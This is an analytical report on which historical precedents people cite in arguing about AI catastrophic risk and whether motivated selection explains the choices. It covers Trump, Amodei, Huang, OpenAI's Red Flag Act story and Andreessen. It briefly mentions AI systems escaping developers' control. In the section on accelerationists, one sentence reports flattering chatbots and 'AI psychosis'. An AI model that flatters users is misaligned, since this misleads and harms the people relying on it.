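# Which precedents each side of the AI risk debate cites, and whether the choice follows from prior conclusions

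## What a precedent does in an argument about acceptable AI risk

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a precedent is an earlier technology, event or institution that a speaker cites as a guide to how people should judge or govern AI. Examples include electricity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The debates are about how large a chance of catastrophe, including human extinction, society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Speakers who disagree about this often cite different precedents, and it is hard for others to tell whether the precedent led a speaker to a conclusion or the speaker already held it.

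On 21 September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself". In the post, which Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) reproduces, he likened people who warn that AI will kill everyone to people who had predicted death from global warming within twelve years. He wrote that law enforcement could rein things in if necessary, but that he would "only encourage" AI.

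Three months earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had used a different precedent to ask for the opposite. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* complained that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine the most powerful models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could block an unsafe release.

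### The argument in steps

Written out in full, with T for the earlier technology, an argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Society accepted (or refused) the risk of T.
2. AI resembles T in the respect that matters for judging its risk.
3. So society should accept (or refuse) the risk of AI.

Step 1 looks like a plain statement of history, but the history is sometimes wrong. Trump's comparison with global warming works only if the climate warnings were false. AFP noted, in a report carried by RTL Today (*Truth Social posts*, 2026), that he had dismissed those warnings despite the scientific evidence. A reader who trusts that evidence has no reason to accept the comparison, and may well draw the opposite lesson, that powerful people sometimes dismiss warnings that are true.

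Calling a past risk "accepted" also doesn't show that it was reasonable to accept, since people have put up with many risks that nobody asked them about. The precedent supports the argument only if accepting the risk was right, or at least sensible given what people knew. For extinction, the historical record also has a selection effect that more research cannot remove, because anyone who looks back at earlier technologies lives in a world where none of them killed everybody.

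Most of the disagreement is over step 2, because any two technologies resemble each other in some way. Trump likens AI to the Industrial Revolution in economic size. That similarity may support a forecast about growth, but it has little bearing on whether an AI system could escape its developers' control, which is what many of the people he was answering fear. Mekelberg's *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* gives an everyday example. Someone who hears of a 10 percent chance of rain may leave the umbrella at home. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the same 10 percent chance to AI killing all humans within a decade, and it would not be sensible to treat the two forecasts alike.

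A precedent from computer security fails in a subtler way. Publishing the details of a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers, and some people take this as a guide to publishing AI research that others could misuse. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, doubts that the advantage carries over. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), he points out that programmers can patch software, whereas the social vulnerabilities that AI exploits may be much harder to patch, or impossible. The two cases are alike in many ways, but they differ in how easily the vulnerabilities can be fixed, and the conclusion depends on that. Amodei's precedent has a similar weakness. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from crashes, but an AI catastrophe on the scale that worries him might leave no investigators alive to learn from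 it.

Even if steps 1 and 2 both hold, the conclusion can claim more than they support. Britain industrialised and also passed laws on factory hours and dangerous machinery, so a close resemblance between AI and the Industrial Revolution fits regulating AI about as well as purely encouraging it. The benefits of AI may be larger or smaller than those of T. The word "accept" is also vague, since it covers both a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-ten risk, though some speakers do use a precedent to set a numerical limit. Another technology may resemble AI just as closely and support the opposite conclusion, in which case a single precedent is one consideration among several.

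### Permissive and cautionary precedents, and institutional models

A permissive precedent is one that a speaker cites to show that people rightly accepted a risk like AI's, or that they overstated one. Trump's post cites the Industrial Revolution and the internet as changes worth having, and global warming as a false alarm. A cautionary precedent is one that a speaker cites to show that a risk like AI's calls for restraint. Mekelberg reports that some people compare the present with the time when physicists first understood what nuclear technology could do, and he quotes the 1939 letter, written by Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of "extremely powerful bombs". The label depends on how the speaker uses the precedent, so global warming would be cautionary if a climate scientist cited it.

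Amodei uses the FAA as an institutional model, which is a precedent cited for the body or rules that governed it. With such a model, step 1 becomes the claim that some institution kept the risk of T tolerable, and step 2 becomes the claim that AI has whatever features the institution relied on, such as a product that inspectors can test before the public uses it. Someone can favour the model without comparing AI's dangers to those of flying, but in practice people tend to make the comparison anyway. A person who asks for an atomic energy agency for AI, for example, partly suggests that AI is like uranium. Maas argues that proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or CERN, the European physics laboratory, imply that AI resembles the body's original subject. In his view, this implied likeness then affects which AI problems people think need global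 governance and whether they think a new organisation is feasible.

People can also argue from the lack of a precedent. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post from 14 September 2026 in which Trump asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He went on to call the danger a hoax. But if industries never do this, it is more alarming when one does, so the same observation could support the opposite conclusion.

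### Four positions, and people who hold two

Four groups make most of these arguments. AI developers run or work for the companies that build advanced AI. Accelerationists think those companies should develop AI faster and under few new restrictions. Safety advocates campaign or argue publicly for restraint because AI could cause a catastrophe. Regulators, here including legislators and heads of government, make or enforce the rules.

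Many people belong to two groups. Trump heads a government and argues as an accelerationist. Amodei is a developer who argues as a safety advocate, and other developers do too. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. In the same article, Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, calls for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

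Others fit their group loosely. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* describes the dispute among technology executives in September 2026. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted slower development of certain models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry depends on, wanted firms to "run as fast as you can" and saw little need for new laws, but said they should stop if a product seems out of control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a slowdown, but said his company had delayed its own models over safety concerns. Amodei and Zuckerberg both run companies that build AI, so their job alone cannot explain why they ask for different policies, and it may not explain their precedents either.

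### Motivated selection

Maas's survey lists 55 comparisons for AI that experts, policymakers and the public have used, and he calls the list non-exhaustive. He sorts them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what it can do for its users (a weapon, a substitute for labour) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). He also notes which issues each comparison brings to a policymaker's attention. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to proliferation and races between states. Comparing it to electricity, fire or the internal combustion engine draws attention to use across many sectors, industrial change and inequality.

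Some of the 55 entries on Maas's list have conflicting implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* picks out "black box", which suggests that nobody can understand the system, and "organism", which suggests that scientists can study its behaviour and development. Only a handful of the entries are historical precedents, and Maas did not count how often anyone uses them. His list shows how wide the choice is, but it provides little evidence about the people choosing.

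Having so many precedents to choose from leaves room for motivated selection, which means choosing a precedent because it supports a conclusion the speaker already holds, or an interest, whether or not they are aware of doing so. The idea rests on work in psychology. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda argued that directional goals bias how people search their memories. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their successes than their failures, and may also build theories about why their personality suits them to study.

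Unlike the usual charge of bad faith, Kunda's account describes people who are sincere and limited in what they can conclude. They do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. They also try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. So motivated selection, if it occurs, should yield respectable precedents, as electricity and nuclear weapons both are.

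The evidence for the memory part of this account is limited. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report a meta-analysis in which people remembered congenial information only slightly better than uncongenial information, with large differences between studies. People sometimes have reason to remember uncongenial facts so that they can rebut them. The reviewers think the clearest sign of motivated reasoning is that people judge evidence more favourably when they like what it shows. They also describe people who change the standard of comparison, measuring a politician they dislike against how politicians should behave and one they like against how other politicians actually behave.

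In arguments about AI, how closely people examine a precedent probably matters more than whether they remember it, since accelerationists already know about the atomic bomb. A speaker may be biased if they examine an unwelcome comparison closely but accept a welcome one with little scrutiny.

Interests that could bias the choice of precedents are easy to find on both sides. The New Republic reports that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Townhall, which supports him, objects that a large regulatory regime for AI would mostly enable regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. Showing that such interests did influence which precedents people cite would take much more evidence.

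### Three explanations and what each predicts

Kunda recounts that critics of motivational explanations had already raised the main objection in the 1970s: people may reach self-serving conclusions because their prior beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, even if no wish is involved. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. What people want to be true is usually also what they believe to be true, so wishes and prior beliefs would lead to the same behaviour. An accelerationist's choice of electricity as a precedent could therefore come from either one.

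One possibility is that the precedent produces the conclusion. For example, a legislator studies how social media spread before anyone regulated it and decides not to wait with AI. If the precedent led her to that conclusion, her AI policy should shift when she learns that she had the history wrong. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea that comparisons change opinions. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health responses. Even in the "virus" group, though, a majority still favored law and order. The experimenters also chose the metaphors for the participants, whereas public figures choose their own, and studies of analogies in politics are more relevant to that choice.

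A speaker may instead choose a precedent to support a conclusion they already hold, which is motivated selection. If so, the precedent should change when the speaker's preferred policy or interest changes, even if their description of AI stays the same.

The shared-cause explanation is that beliefs about what AI is produce both the choice of precedent and the conclusion about risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology, along with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal despite their transformative effects. They contrast this view with the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Anyone who shares their belief will find electricity an obvious comparison and see less need for emergency measures, whether or not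 they want to reach that conclusion. The explanation predicts that people who agree about what AI is will cite similar precedents even when their interests conflict.

The three can mix, and beliefs about AI may come from wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the effects of belief and desire. Participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some of them without knowing its results. Both prior belief and desire contributed to the bias in their ratings. Nobody can run that experiment on Trump or Amodei, but a rougher substitute is to study people who are publicly known to have changed their beliefs, employer or preferred policy at a particular date.

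### What the record contains

Researchers have studied AI metaphors in classrooms, hospitals and the press, but *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of work mainly from 2025, lists the language of AI safety among the areas that still lack an academic metaphor analysis. The evidence therefore has to come from the statements that cite precedents. For each statement, this report records the date, speaker, forum, precedent, lesson drawn and policy asked for.

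| Date | Speaker | Forum | Precedent | Lesson drawn | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2026 | Trump | Truth Social post | Industrial Revolution, internet | AI will bring growth on an even larger scale | Encourage AI and leave abuses to law enforcement |
| 21 September 2026 | Trump | Truth Social post | Warnings about global warming | Predictions of doom prove false | The same |
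| June 2026 | Amodei | Essay on his own website | Federal Aviation Administration | Dangerous products need independent tests before release | Mandatory testing, with government power to block releases |

The audience may affect which precedent a speaker cites. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully, provided they knew this before they saw the information. A speaker who cites one precedent to investors and another to a legislative committee may be tailoring the message, or may have thought harder before the hearing.

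Full texts are better than extracts because only a full text can show which precedents an author left out. If a long essay on catastrophic risk never mentions nuclear weapons, that is evidence about its author's choices, but a three-sentence quotation is too short for the omission to mean anything. The record also includes, by design, cases that break each group's pattern, such as an accelerationist who cites the bomb as a warning or a safety advocate who cites electricity with approval.

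Most of the speakers are prominent people whose words appeared in the English-language press, and deliberately searching for exceptions makes exceptions look more common than they are. The entries can show that a pattern exists and that particular people depart from it, but because the sample is not random, they cannot be used to estimate percentages for any group.

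## AI developers: electricity, cars and the dispute over nuclear weapons

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that selling AI chips to China was risky, because a model running on them could find ways to break into American software. Huang replied that the same logic would apply to microprocessors and memory chips, and that Patel "might as well say it to electricity".

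People who compare AI to electricity are claiming that AI is an input to nearly everything, so most of its value comes from wide use. Arms factories use electricity too, but people don't judge electricity by that use. A year earlier, OpenAI's policy document *AI in America* had put AI in the same class without naming electricity. It said that AI "is not social media" and called it an infrastructure technology. This classification matters because governments usually help to build infrastructure, whereas many legislators regret not regulating social media.

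The comparison with electricity gives little guidance about catastrophe. Electricity kills people through shocks and fires, but the accidents are local, and engineers learn from them and change the wiring rules. An electric current doesn't make plans or copy itself to another grid, and an operator can switch it off. Maas's survey also lists fire, which is a slightly better match because it spreads by itself. But if a fire destroys a city, other cities remain and can help rebuild it.

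Huang's version also depends on governments not restricting such basic inputs. Patel answered that the United States already restricts exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. Huang replied only that American firms sell a lot of memory and processors to China, and that he thinks they are right to do so.

### OpenAI and the Red Flag Act

The main precedent in OpenAI's "Economic Blueprint" is the car. OpenAI (2025) released the document on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In the foreword, Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, writes that Europeans invented the car and Britain had some of the earliest ones, but regulation stunted the British industry. He says the Red Flag Act of 1865 required a person with a flag to walk ahead of any car and wave the car aside for horses, and limited cars to 4 miles per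 hour. In the United States, by his account, cities instead supported the switch from horses, states invested in roads, the federal government provided a national highway system, and the country became the centre of the world's car industry.

OpenAI uses this history to argue that the federal government should pre-empt state rules on frontier models, the most capable language models. It says that Washington helped carmakers partly by pre-empting "a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules". Under its proposal, developers that volunteered to work with federal agencies on testing would be exempt from state rules on the kinds of risk those agencies handle. The document uses motoring language throughout, with "rules of the road" for AI and users and outside developers "behind the wheel". That last image affects who is held responsible for harm, since people tend to blame a crash on the driver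 before the manufacturer.

Parliament passed the 1865 Act to regulate steam traction engines, twenty years before Carl Benz built his first working car. These engines hauled loads and farm machinery along public roads and could weigh as much as 14 tons. An 1861 Act had allowed them 10 miles per hour. According to Public Record Office Victoria, the state archive in Melbourne, the 1865 amendments cut this to 4 on country roads and 2 in towns. Each engine also needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least sixty yards in front with the flag. Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* quotes the speed clause, which applied to any "locomotive" on a public highway, a term broad enough to cover petrol cars when they arrived.

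Parliament removed the flag requirement in an Act of 1878, as the magazine Motor Sport explains. *The growth of motor traffic*, in Traffic in Towns, dates the first drive by car on a British road to 1888, in an imported Benz three-wheeler. Somebody still had to walk ahead of the car, at twenty yards instead of sixty, the speed limits still applied, and some local authorities went on demanding a flag. In November 1896, a new Act exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules and set a limit of 14 miles per hour. So OpenAI is wrong about the flag, but a motorist in 1890 was still legally required to have someone walk ahead.

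It is harder to settle whether the law explains Britain's slow start. OpenAI's best support comes from the economic historian James Foreman-Peck, who argues in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that the restrictions markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain until 1896. Few entrepreneurs will develop a product for a market the law has nearly closed, and by the time the law relaxes, firms abroad have a lead. France had good roads and no such prohibitions, and around 1900 it had the strongest demand for cars in the world. Foreman-Peck also suspects that the damage continued after 1896. Average speeds in the French road trials rose from about 12 miles per hour in 1895 to about 31 in 1900, while British law still limited drivers to 14. The idea of a petrol vehicle was already present in Britain, where the English inventor Edward Butler showed plans for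 a petrol tricycle in London in 1884, the year before Benz finished his car.

Other evidence in the same paper limits how much the law can explain. Foreman-Peck counts 334 makers entering car production in Britain between 1895 and 1904, slightly more than the 322 in France and over three times the 94 in Germany, where the car was invented. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles, and Traffic in Towns says that the Acts held the car back "for a few years". In 1900 the motoring enthusiast John Scott Montagu blamed unsound finance and company boards without practical motorists, as Veteran Car Run recounts, and he was scathing about a promoter who had bought up patents of little or no value. Cheap coal and efficient steam engines may also have given British engineers less reason to work on petrol ones. The law probably delayed the British car industry by several years and lost it some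 inventions, which did real harm but did not stunt the industry.

The American half of OpenAI's story is weaker. Foreman-Peck says poor roads outside the cities held back the early American industry. Even so, American firms built 21,692 cars in 1904, against about 16,900 in France, and Congress did not pass its first general law to fund highways until 1916. Federal roads may have helped the industry to grow, but they came too late to explain how it took the lead. The federal government never took over traffic law either, and the states still write most of it and license drivers. One state, Vermont, did adopt a law similar to the British one in 1894 and later repealed it, according to a blog post by Emilio Kyprianou for the Open University's law school.

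OpenAI uses Vermont as an example of a foolish state rule, but the Red Flag Act was a national law, so Parliament's mistake bound drivers across Britain. Drivers in New York could ignore Vermont's rule. If anything, the comparison supports letting states try different rules, which is the opposite of what OpenAI wanted from it.

In *Star-Spangled AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to equating basic safety rules with a walking-pace speed limit. ARI also read the document as an attempt to win the favour of the incoming administration, and recalled that two years earlier OpenAI had been stressing the risks of frontier models and the need for government oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, called the red-flag passage and the text around it highly disingenuous. He described the plan as an optional safe harbour, which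 companies could use for protection from state rules and ignore when it was inconvenient.

Yet both critics liked much of the policy. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the concrete requests, and ARI praised the proposals for faster permits and for sharing security information between government and developers. Neither needed the car story to reach these views. The story mainly supports the request for pre-emption, which both critics attacked.

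OpenAI could make a better argument from the same history. Parliament wrote a law for 14-ton engines, but the law later applied to light vehicles that nobody had foreseen, and Parliament did not relax it until eight years after the first car appeared on a British road. Legislators who write rules for today's chatbots could make the same mistake with whatever follows them, which is a good reason to make AI rules, state or federal, easy to revise. The Independent reports that the Act followed intense lobbying by carriage operators and the railways. If that contested account is right, the history may also be a warning about established firms using safety law against newcomers, and by 2025 OpenAI was an established firm.

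None of this bears much on catastrophic risk. Britain repealed a law that was too strict and caught up within a couple of decades, but a catastrophe may leave nobody to correct a law that was too lax. Later in the document, OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and asks the government to help mitigate them, but the car comparison doesn't show how much of that risk would be acceptable.

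### Amodei, Huang and the nuclear comparison

In January 2026 the Trump administration was easing a ban on exports of advanced AI chips so that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic about it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said the decision was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* includes the rest of the sentence, in which the seller brags that Boeing made the casings.

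The remark about casings is a reply to supporters of the sales, who say that America wins if the world builds its AI on American technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, Amodei treats that gain as minor beside the disaster of helping China build powerful AI. He expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", very likely within several years. A government that alone possessed it could use it for surveillance, propaganda, strategy and swarms of armed drones, and its rivals might have no defence. Each generation of AI can also help to build the next, so the leader could be hard to catch. Chips are the main bottleneck, and China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. On this view, selling them to China supplies the ingredient it most lacks in the years when it matters most.

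Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that AI could be worse than the bomb in one respect. He isn't confident that nuclear deterrence would work against a powerful AI, which might locate missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the essay for Fortune, highlights the claim that powerful AI may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, a period that includes the whole history of nuclear weapons.

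When Patel put the Boeing line to him in April, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then offered a milder one, that chips resemble enriched uranium because both have good and bad uses, and Huang called that a "lousy analogy". His first reason was that China already has what it needs. They were discussing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws and that the company was withholding from the public. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, of a type abundant in China. He argued that Chinese firms have plenty of energy, so they can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that the country has half the world's AI researchers.

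His second reason is that if Chinese developers keep building on Nvidia's chips and software, their models will run best on American hardware wherever they spread. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will optimise for Huawei's chips, and Huang thinks Chinese standards could then dominate abroad. He also objects that comparing AI to a nuclear bomb will make people hate and fear it, which he likened to frightening students away from radiology by telling them that computers will read all the scans. To make AI less dangerous, he wants American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use it for.

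Huang also made a simpler argument to a Stanford class, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people own Nvidia GPUs, the graphics processors from which its AI chips developed, and that he recommends them to his own family but wouldn't recommend an atomic bomb to anybody. His point is fair for a single graphics card, but Amodei worries about large numbers of chips in data centres controlled by a rival government. The number of people who play games on a single card is little evidence about that risk.

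Patel argued that additional chips matter even if China already has some, because a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. He also asked why China would still want Nvidia's products if it had all the computing power it needs. Huang answered that the products are better and easier to program. He also said that the United States has a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else. That claim makes it harder to believe that extra chips would change nothing for China.

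Amodei's comparison has its own problems. Unlike a nuclear warhead, an H200 has a range of uses, including drug research and advertising as well as cyberattacks. Comparing China to North Korea is also strange because, by Amodei's own account, North Korea has no significant AI industry, while China is second only to the United States. Chip sales would therefore speed up an existing programme rather than create one. Patel's comparison to uranium is closer, because uranium's quantity and grade matter too, and its buyer may also have peaceful plans.

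But even if uranium is the right precedent, it doesn't clearly support a ban. Countries do trade low-enriched uranium for power stations, subject to inspection. The American government's terms for selling the H200 are a little like that. According to TechRadar, Nvidia may sell only to approved customers, whom officials vet for military ties. TechRadar also calls the enforcement murky, since front companies can hide the real buyer. Tom's Hardware cites public documents showing that Chinese universities with close links to the arms industry acquired servers containing an older Nvidia chip. Huang replies that the Chinese military will avoid American technology, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. For the policy, the factual question of how well anyone can track chips after a sale matters more than whether a chip resembles a bomb.

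### What each company stood to gain

Nvidia had a great deal at stake. NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea'* reports that the administration approved the H200 sales after intense lobbying by Huang, with a 25 percent fee going to the US government. Huang told Patel that China is the world's second-largest computing market, where Nvidia used to have a very large share. Mowshowitz, reviewing the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, treats Huang as a chief executive "talking his agenda and book".

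| Date | Speaker and forum | Precedent | Policy it served | Likely effect on the speaker's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | OpenAI, Economic Blueprint | Red Flag Act and American support for cars | Federal pre-emption of state rules, with voluntary testing | Fewer binding rules |
| 20 January 2026 | Amodei, interview at Davos | Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | No advanced chip sales to China | Weaker Chinese rivals, but friction with an investor |
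| April 2026 | Huang, Patel's podcast | Electricity, microprocessors and memory chips | Chip sales to China | Higher sales |
| April 2026 | Huang, Patel's podcast | Decline of the American telecommunications industry, which he blames on policy | The same | The same |

Huang's precedents suggest motivated selection more strongly than his financial interest alone does. When discussing danger, he compared chips to electricity, which works the same whoever generates it. But when Patel suggested that Chinese buyers might drop Nvidia as easily as they had turned from Tesla to local electric cars, Huang answered "We are not a car" and cited x86 and ARM, two families of processor design that customers find hard to leave. He described chips as a generic input in one answer and as nearly irreplaceable in the other, and both descriptions favoured selling them. He could correctly reply that a product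 can have ordinary dangers and unusual software, but he didn't explain why electricity was a good guide to the dangers of chips.

Anthropic's interest is less clear. Huang complained that export controls give up a whole market "for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic. Controls do hold back Chinese competitors, and they may leave more chips for American firms that can't get enough. But Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) describes Nvidia as a major Anthropic investor, and Anthropic runs its models partly on Nvidia hardware. Anthropic's chief executive still compared Nvidia's sales to arming North Korea, which he probably would not have done if he were thinking only of the next few quarters.

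Amodei has used other precedents in ways that seem to go against his company's interest. His proposal to copy aircraft certification would let the government block Anthropic's own releases. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also questions the most reassuring precedent for someone selling automation, that workers have always recovered from new technology. He thinks it may not hold this time because earlier machines replaced a small part of what people can do and left them other work to move into, whereas AI could affect far more of their abilities, and faster. In the essay he also lists AI companies among the threats, after governments, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

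A cynic could attribute each of these to self-interest. Certification may burden small competitors more than Anthropic, and an investor could hear a warning about mass job losses as a promise of enormous revenue. But Amodei could have reassured customers and regulators far more easily by comparing AI to electricity, and his choice not to suggests that his beliefs about AI have some influence apart from his commercial interest. Huang describes AI as a stack of industries, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top, which makes electricity a natural comparison. Amodei describes a population of geniuses under one government's control, which makes nuclear weapons an obvious one. The shared-cause explanation therefore fits both men, though Huang's beliefs and commercial interest both favor the electricity comparison, and nothing he said to Patel or at Stanford shows which of them led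 him to it.

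## Accelerationists and sceptics of catastrophe: electricity, past panics and nuclear power

The accelerationist Marc Andreessen compared AI to electricity well before Jensen Huang did. In June 2023 a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In it he ranked AI with electricity and microchips and said it was probably more important than either. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, quotes him as saying he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. That October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, listing "existential risk" among the slogans of what he called a sixty-year campaign to demoralise people about technology.

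The essays contain two historical arguments about caution. One is that people have panicked over most important technologies and the panics were irrational. The other is that caution about nuclear power was itself a catastrophe. These arguments need different evidence, and someone could accept either without the other, though they are easy to conflate.

### Alarms about earlier technologies

Andreessen writes that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and gives electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He defines a moral panic as a social contagion that convinces people a technology will destroy the world or society. He relies for the history on Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper articles. He grants that many technologies did lead to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But he objects that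 panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

He is most convincing on jobs. People have feared mass unemployment since the mechanical loom, and within his own career they feared it from outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. Yet by late 2019, he says, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. Economists could check the prediction each time, and he offers an explanation for why it was wrong: machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire people to make them. This is decent evidence about employment, although it is open to Amodei's objection that earlier machines replaced only a small part of what people can do. It is hardly evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system.

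Measuring how often alarms are false requires a list compiled without knowing how each one turned out, such as every technology that a major newspaper called dangerous in 1925. Pessimists Archive is not compiled that way. A guest essay in the Daily Maverick describes its articles on typewriters, radio, cars and air travel as "amusing in hindsight", a description that would not fit alarms that came true. In the 1920s some American doctors correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, and the warnings about asbestos were also right. Maas notes in his survey for the Institute for Law & AI that early debates about nanotechnology drew on comparisons with both asbestos and genetically modified organisms, so those debates included at least one alarm that had proved true.

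Several of the Archive's subjects are also hard to judge. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so the people who feared them had a point, even if most of us would still choose to have cars. And when an alarm leads to rules that prevent the harm, it looks false afterwards. Flying, for example, became very safe only after decades of crash investigations and certification.

A fair list might still show that most alarms were exaggerated. If 95 out of 100 came to nothing and AI were a random draw from that list, the alarm about it would have a 5 percent chance of being right. Those odds would be reassuring about a fear that radio would ruin conversation, but not about extinction. An accelerationist could reply that the list should contain only warnings that a technology would kill everyone, all of which have been false. But there have been few serious warnings of that kind, and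 nobody would be alive to record a true one, so the perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems.

Safety advocates also object that the people raising this alarm are different. The Daily Maverick essay says outraged journalists wrote most of the old articles, whereas many of the people warning about AI build it. Andreessen gives three explanations for why builders would warn about their own work. He says some are boasting, as the mathematician John von Neumann suggested of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Others are paid to be worried. He thinks the rest belong to something like a doomsday cult, in a long Western tradition of sects that expected the world to end.

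He advises readers to watch what the builders do and ignore what they say. In 2023 that was a fair challenge, since companies whose leaders warned of extinction were building more powerful models as fast as they could. It is weaker now that Amodei and Altman have asked for slower development of certain models, because people who are boasting don't usually ask for something that could cost them money. The comparison with sects fails because a failed prophecy of the Second Coming is evidence about prophets, not about whether software can pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend.

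Predictions about AI itself have a mixed record. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections and that this has not materialised. But AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering chatbots, including what some call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. If forecasters are this unreliable, the accelerationists' confidence that nothing terrible will happen is less credible too.

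Andreessen bases his conclusion about extinction on his view of what AI is, rather than on history. He calls the idea that AI could decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, the alarm is false regardless of past panics over radio, but if AI systems can pursue goals of their own, those panics are a poor guide. Safety advocates mostly reply that a system doesn't have to be alive to be dangerous. A chess program isn't alive and has no desires in the human sense, yet it reliably finds moves that beat its opponent.

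### Nuclear power as a warning against caution

In the manifesto, Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back from an activity that might cause serious harm, even if the harm is unproven. He says that people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and that this was "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". By his account, President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and America should have built them. He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that it could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and that slowing it down will lead to deaths that are "a form of murder".

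The nuclear argument is better than the one about panics because it includes the harm caused by inaction. Coal smoke kills many people every year, while nuclear plants kill very few for the electricity they produce, even counting accidents. Countries that burned coal for decades instead of using nuclear power probably had more deaths as a result, as well as higher carbon emissions. Nobody holds a public inquiry into deaths from ordinary air pollution after a reactor is cancelled, so regulators tend to hear much more about the risks of building than about the risks of not building. The same problem applies to medical research that AI could speed up, since the patients whom faster research would have saved don't know who they are.

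The argument first requires that caution stopped the plants. Legal scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern, so Andreessen's account of its origin is doubtful. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Costs were rising, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. Safety rules caused some of the increase in costs, but economists disagree about how much.

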